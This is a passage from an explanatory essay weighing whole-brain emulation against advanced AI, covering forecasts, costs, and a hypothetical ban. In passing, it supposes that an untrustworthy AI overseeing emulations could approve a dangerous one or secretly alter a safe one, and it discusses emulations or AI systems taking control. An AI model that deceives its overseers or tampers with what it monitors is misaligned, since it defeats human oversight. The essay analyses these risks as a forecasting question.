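If going straight to AI carries a 20% risk, developing emulation first is safer only if r is below about 13%. *Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons Bostrom gives for why r might be lower. AI would arrive less abruptly in a world that already had many fast emulations. Emulations smarter than humans would be closer in ability to the AI they had to control. And the leading emulation project might be far enough ahead to develop AI with little interference. Bostrom also thinks promoting emulation makes more sense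 for someone who expects the two technologies to arrive at about the same time.

Few people now expect emulation to come first. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. According to the 2026 memo, experts forecast emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and they generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds. Lifland and colleagues think that an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Emulation could come first only if their forecast were wrong by more than 15 years.

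In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher describes starting work on emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, hoping AI models that took their thought and behaviour from human brains would share more of our values. AI has developed so quickly that the researcher is now less certain of this and gives more weight to other benefits of emulation.

Advanced AI could make emulation possible much sooner than the 2040s. The memo estimates that even with such help, the work would take about six months if everything went right the first time, but probably over a year. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, tissue takes weeks to prepare, and a careful team would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a person's brain. By then, AI systems would already have had a year or more to change the world.

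In that case, an emulation with bad values would be much less likely to take control, because more capable systems would already be there to stop it. An AI could watch a fast emulation continuously, which people cannot do, and might learn to recognise dishonesty in its neural activity. But this oversight would be only as trustworthy as the AI, and Lifland and colleagues predict an AI researcher that they think companies are not on track to align. An untrustworthy AI could approve a dangerous emulation or alter a safe one.

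There would also be less reason to run emulations in large numbers. The memo estimates that an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the living expert, and AI would be cheaper still. The pressure on employers to copy whoever worked hardest and minded deletion least would mostly disappear. A few emulations could still matter a great deal. Becoming an emulation would add little to the power of a ruler who already controlled a country's AI systems, but he would never have to die and give that power up.

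Some people would still want emulations for their judgement, because they would be known to have human minds and could help decide what AI should do. The memo is sceptical even of this use, because researchers can see more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person, and living people can be consulted without destroying their brains. It also doubts that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's.

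The question of whether the first emulation has safe values would become fully relevant again if governments stopped advanced AI before it overtook people. In Emma's story, AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s, governments ban anything more powerful, and by 2080 emulation is the most promising route the ban still allows. The memo estimates only about a 1% chance of a lasting ban in a world where emulations would be useful.

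Such a ban would have to last through the testing as well as the building. Suppose building the first emulation takes 12 months and testing it takes another three years. If the ban has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it has a 35% chance of lasting until the emulation works but only a 1.5% chance of lasting until the tests are finished. If the monthly chance of collapse is 1%, those figures rise to 89% and 62%. The project would have good reason to skip the tests at the higher monthly risk and to complete them at the lower one, so the emulation's safety might depend more on how firmly governments held to the ban than on the project's own caution.
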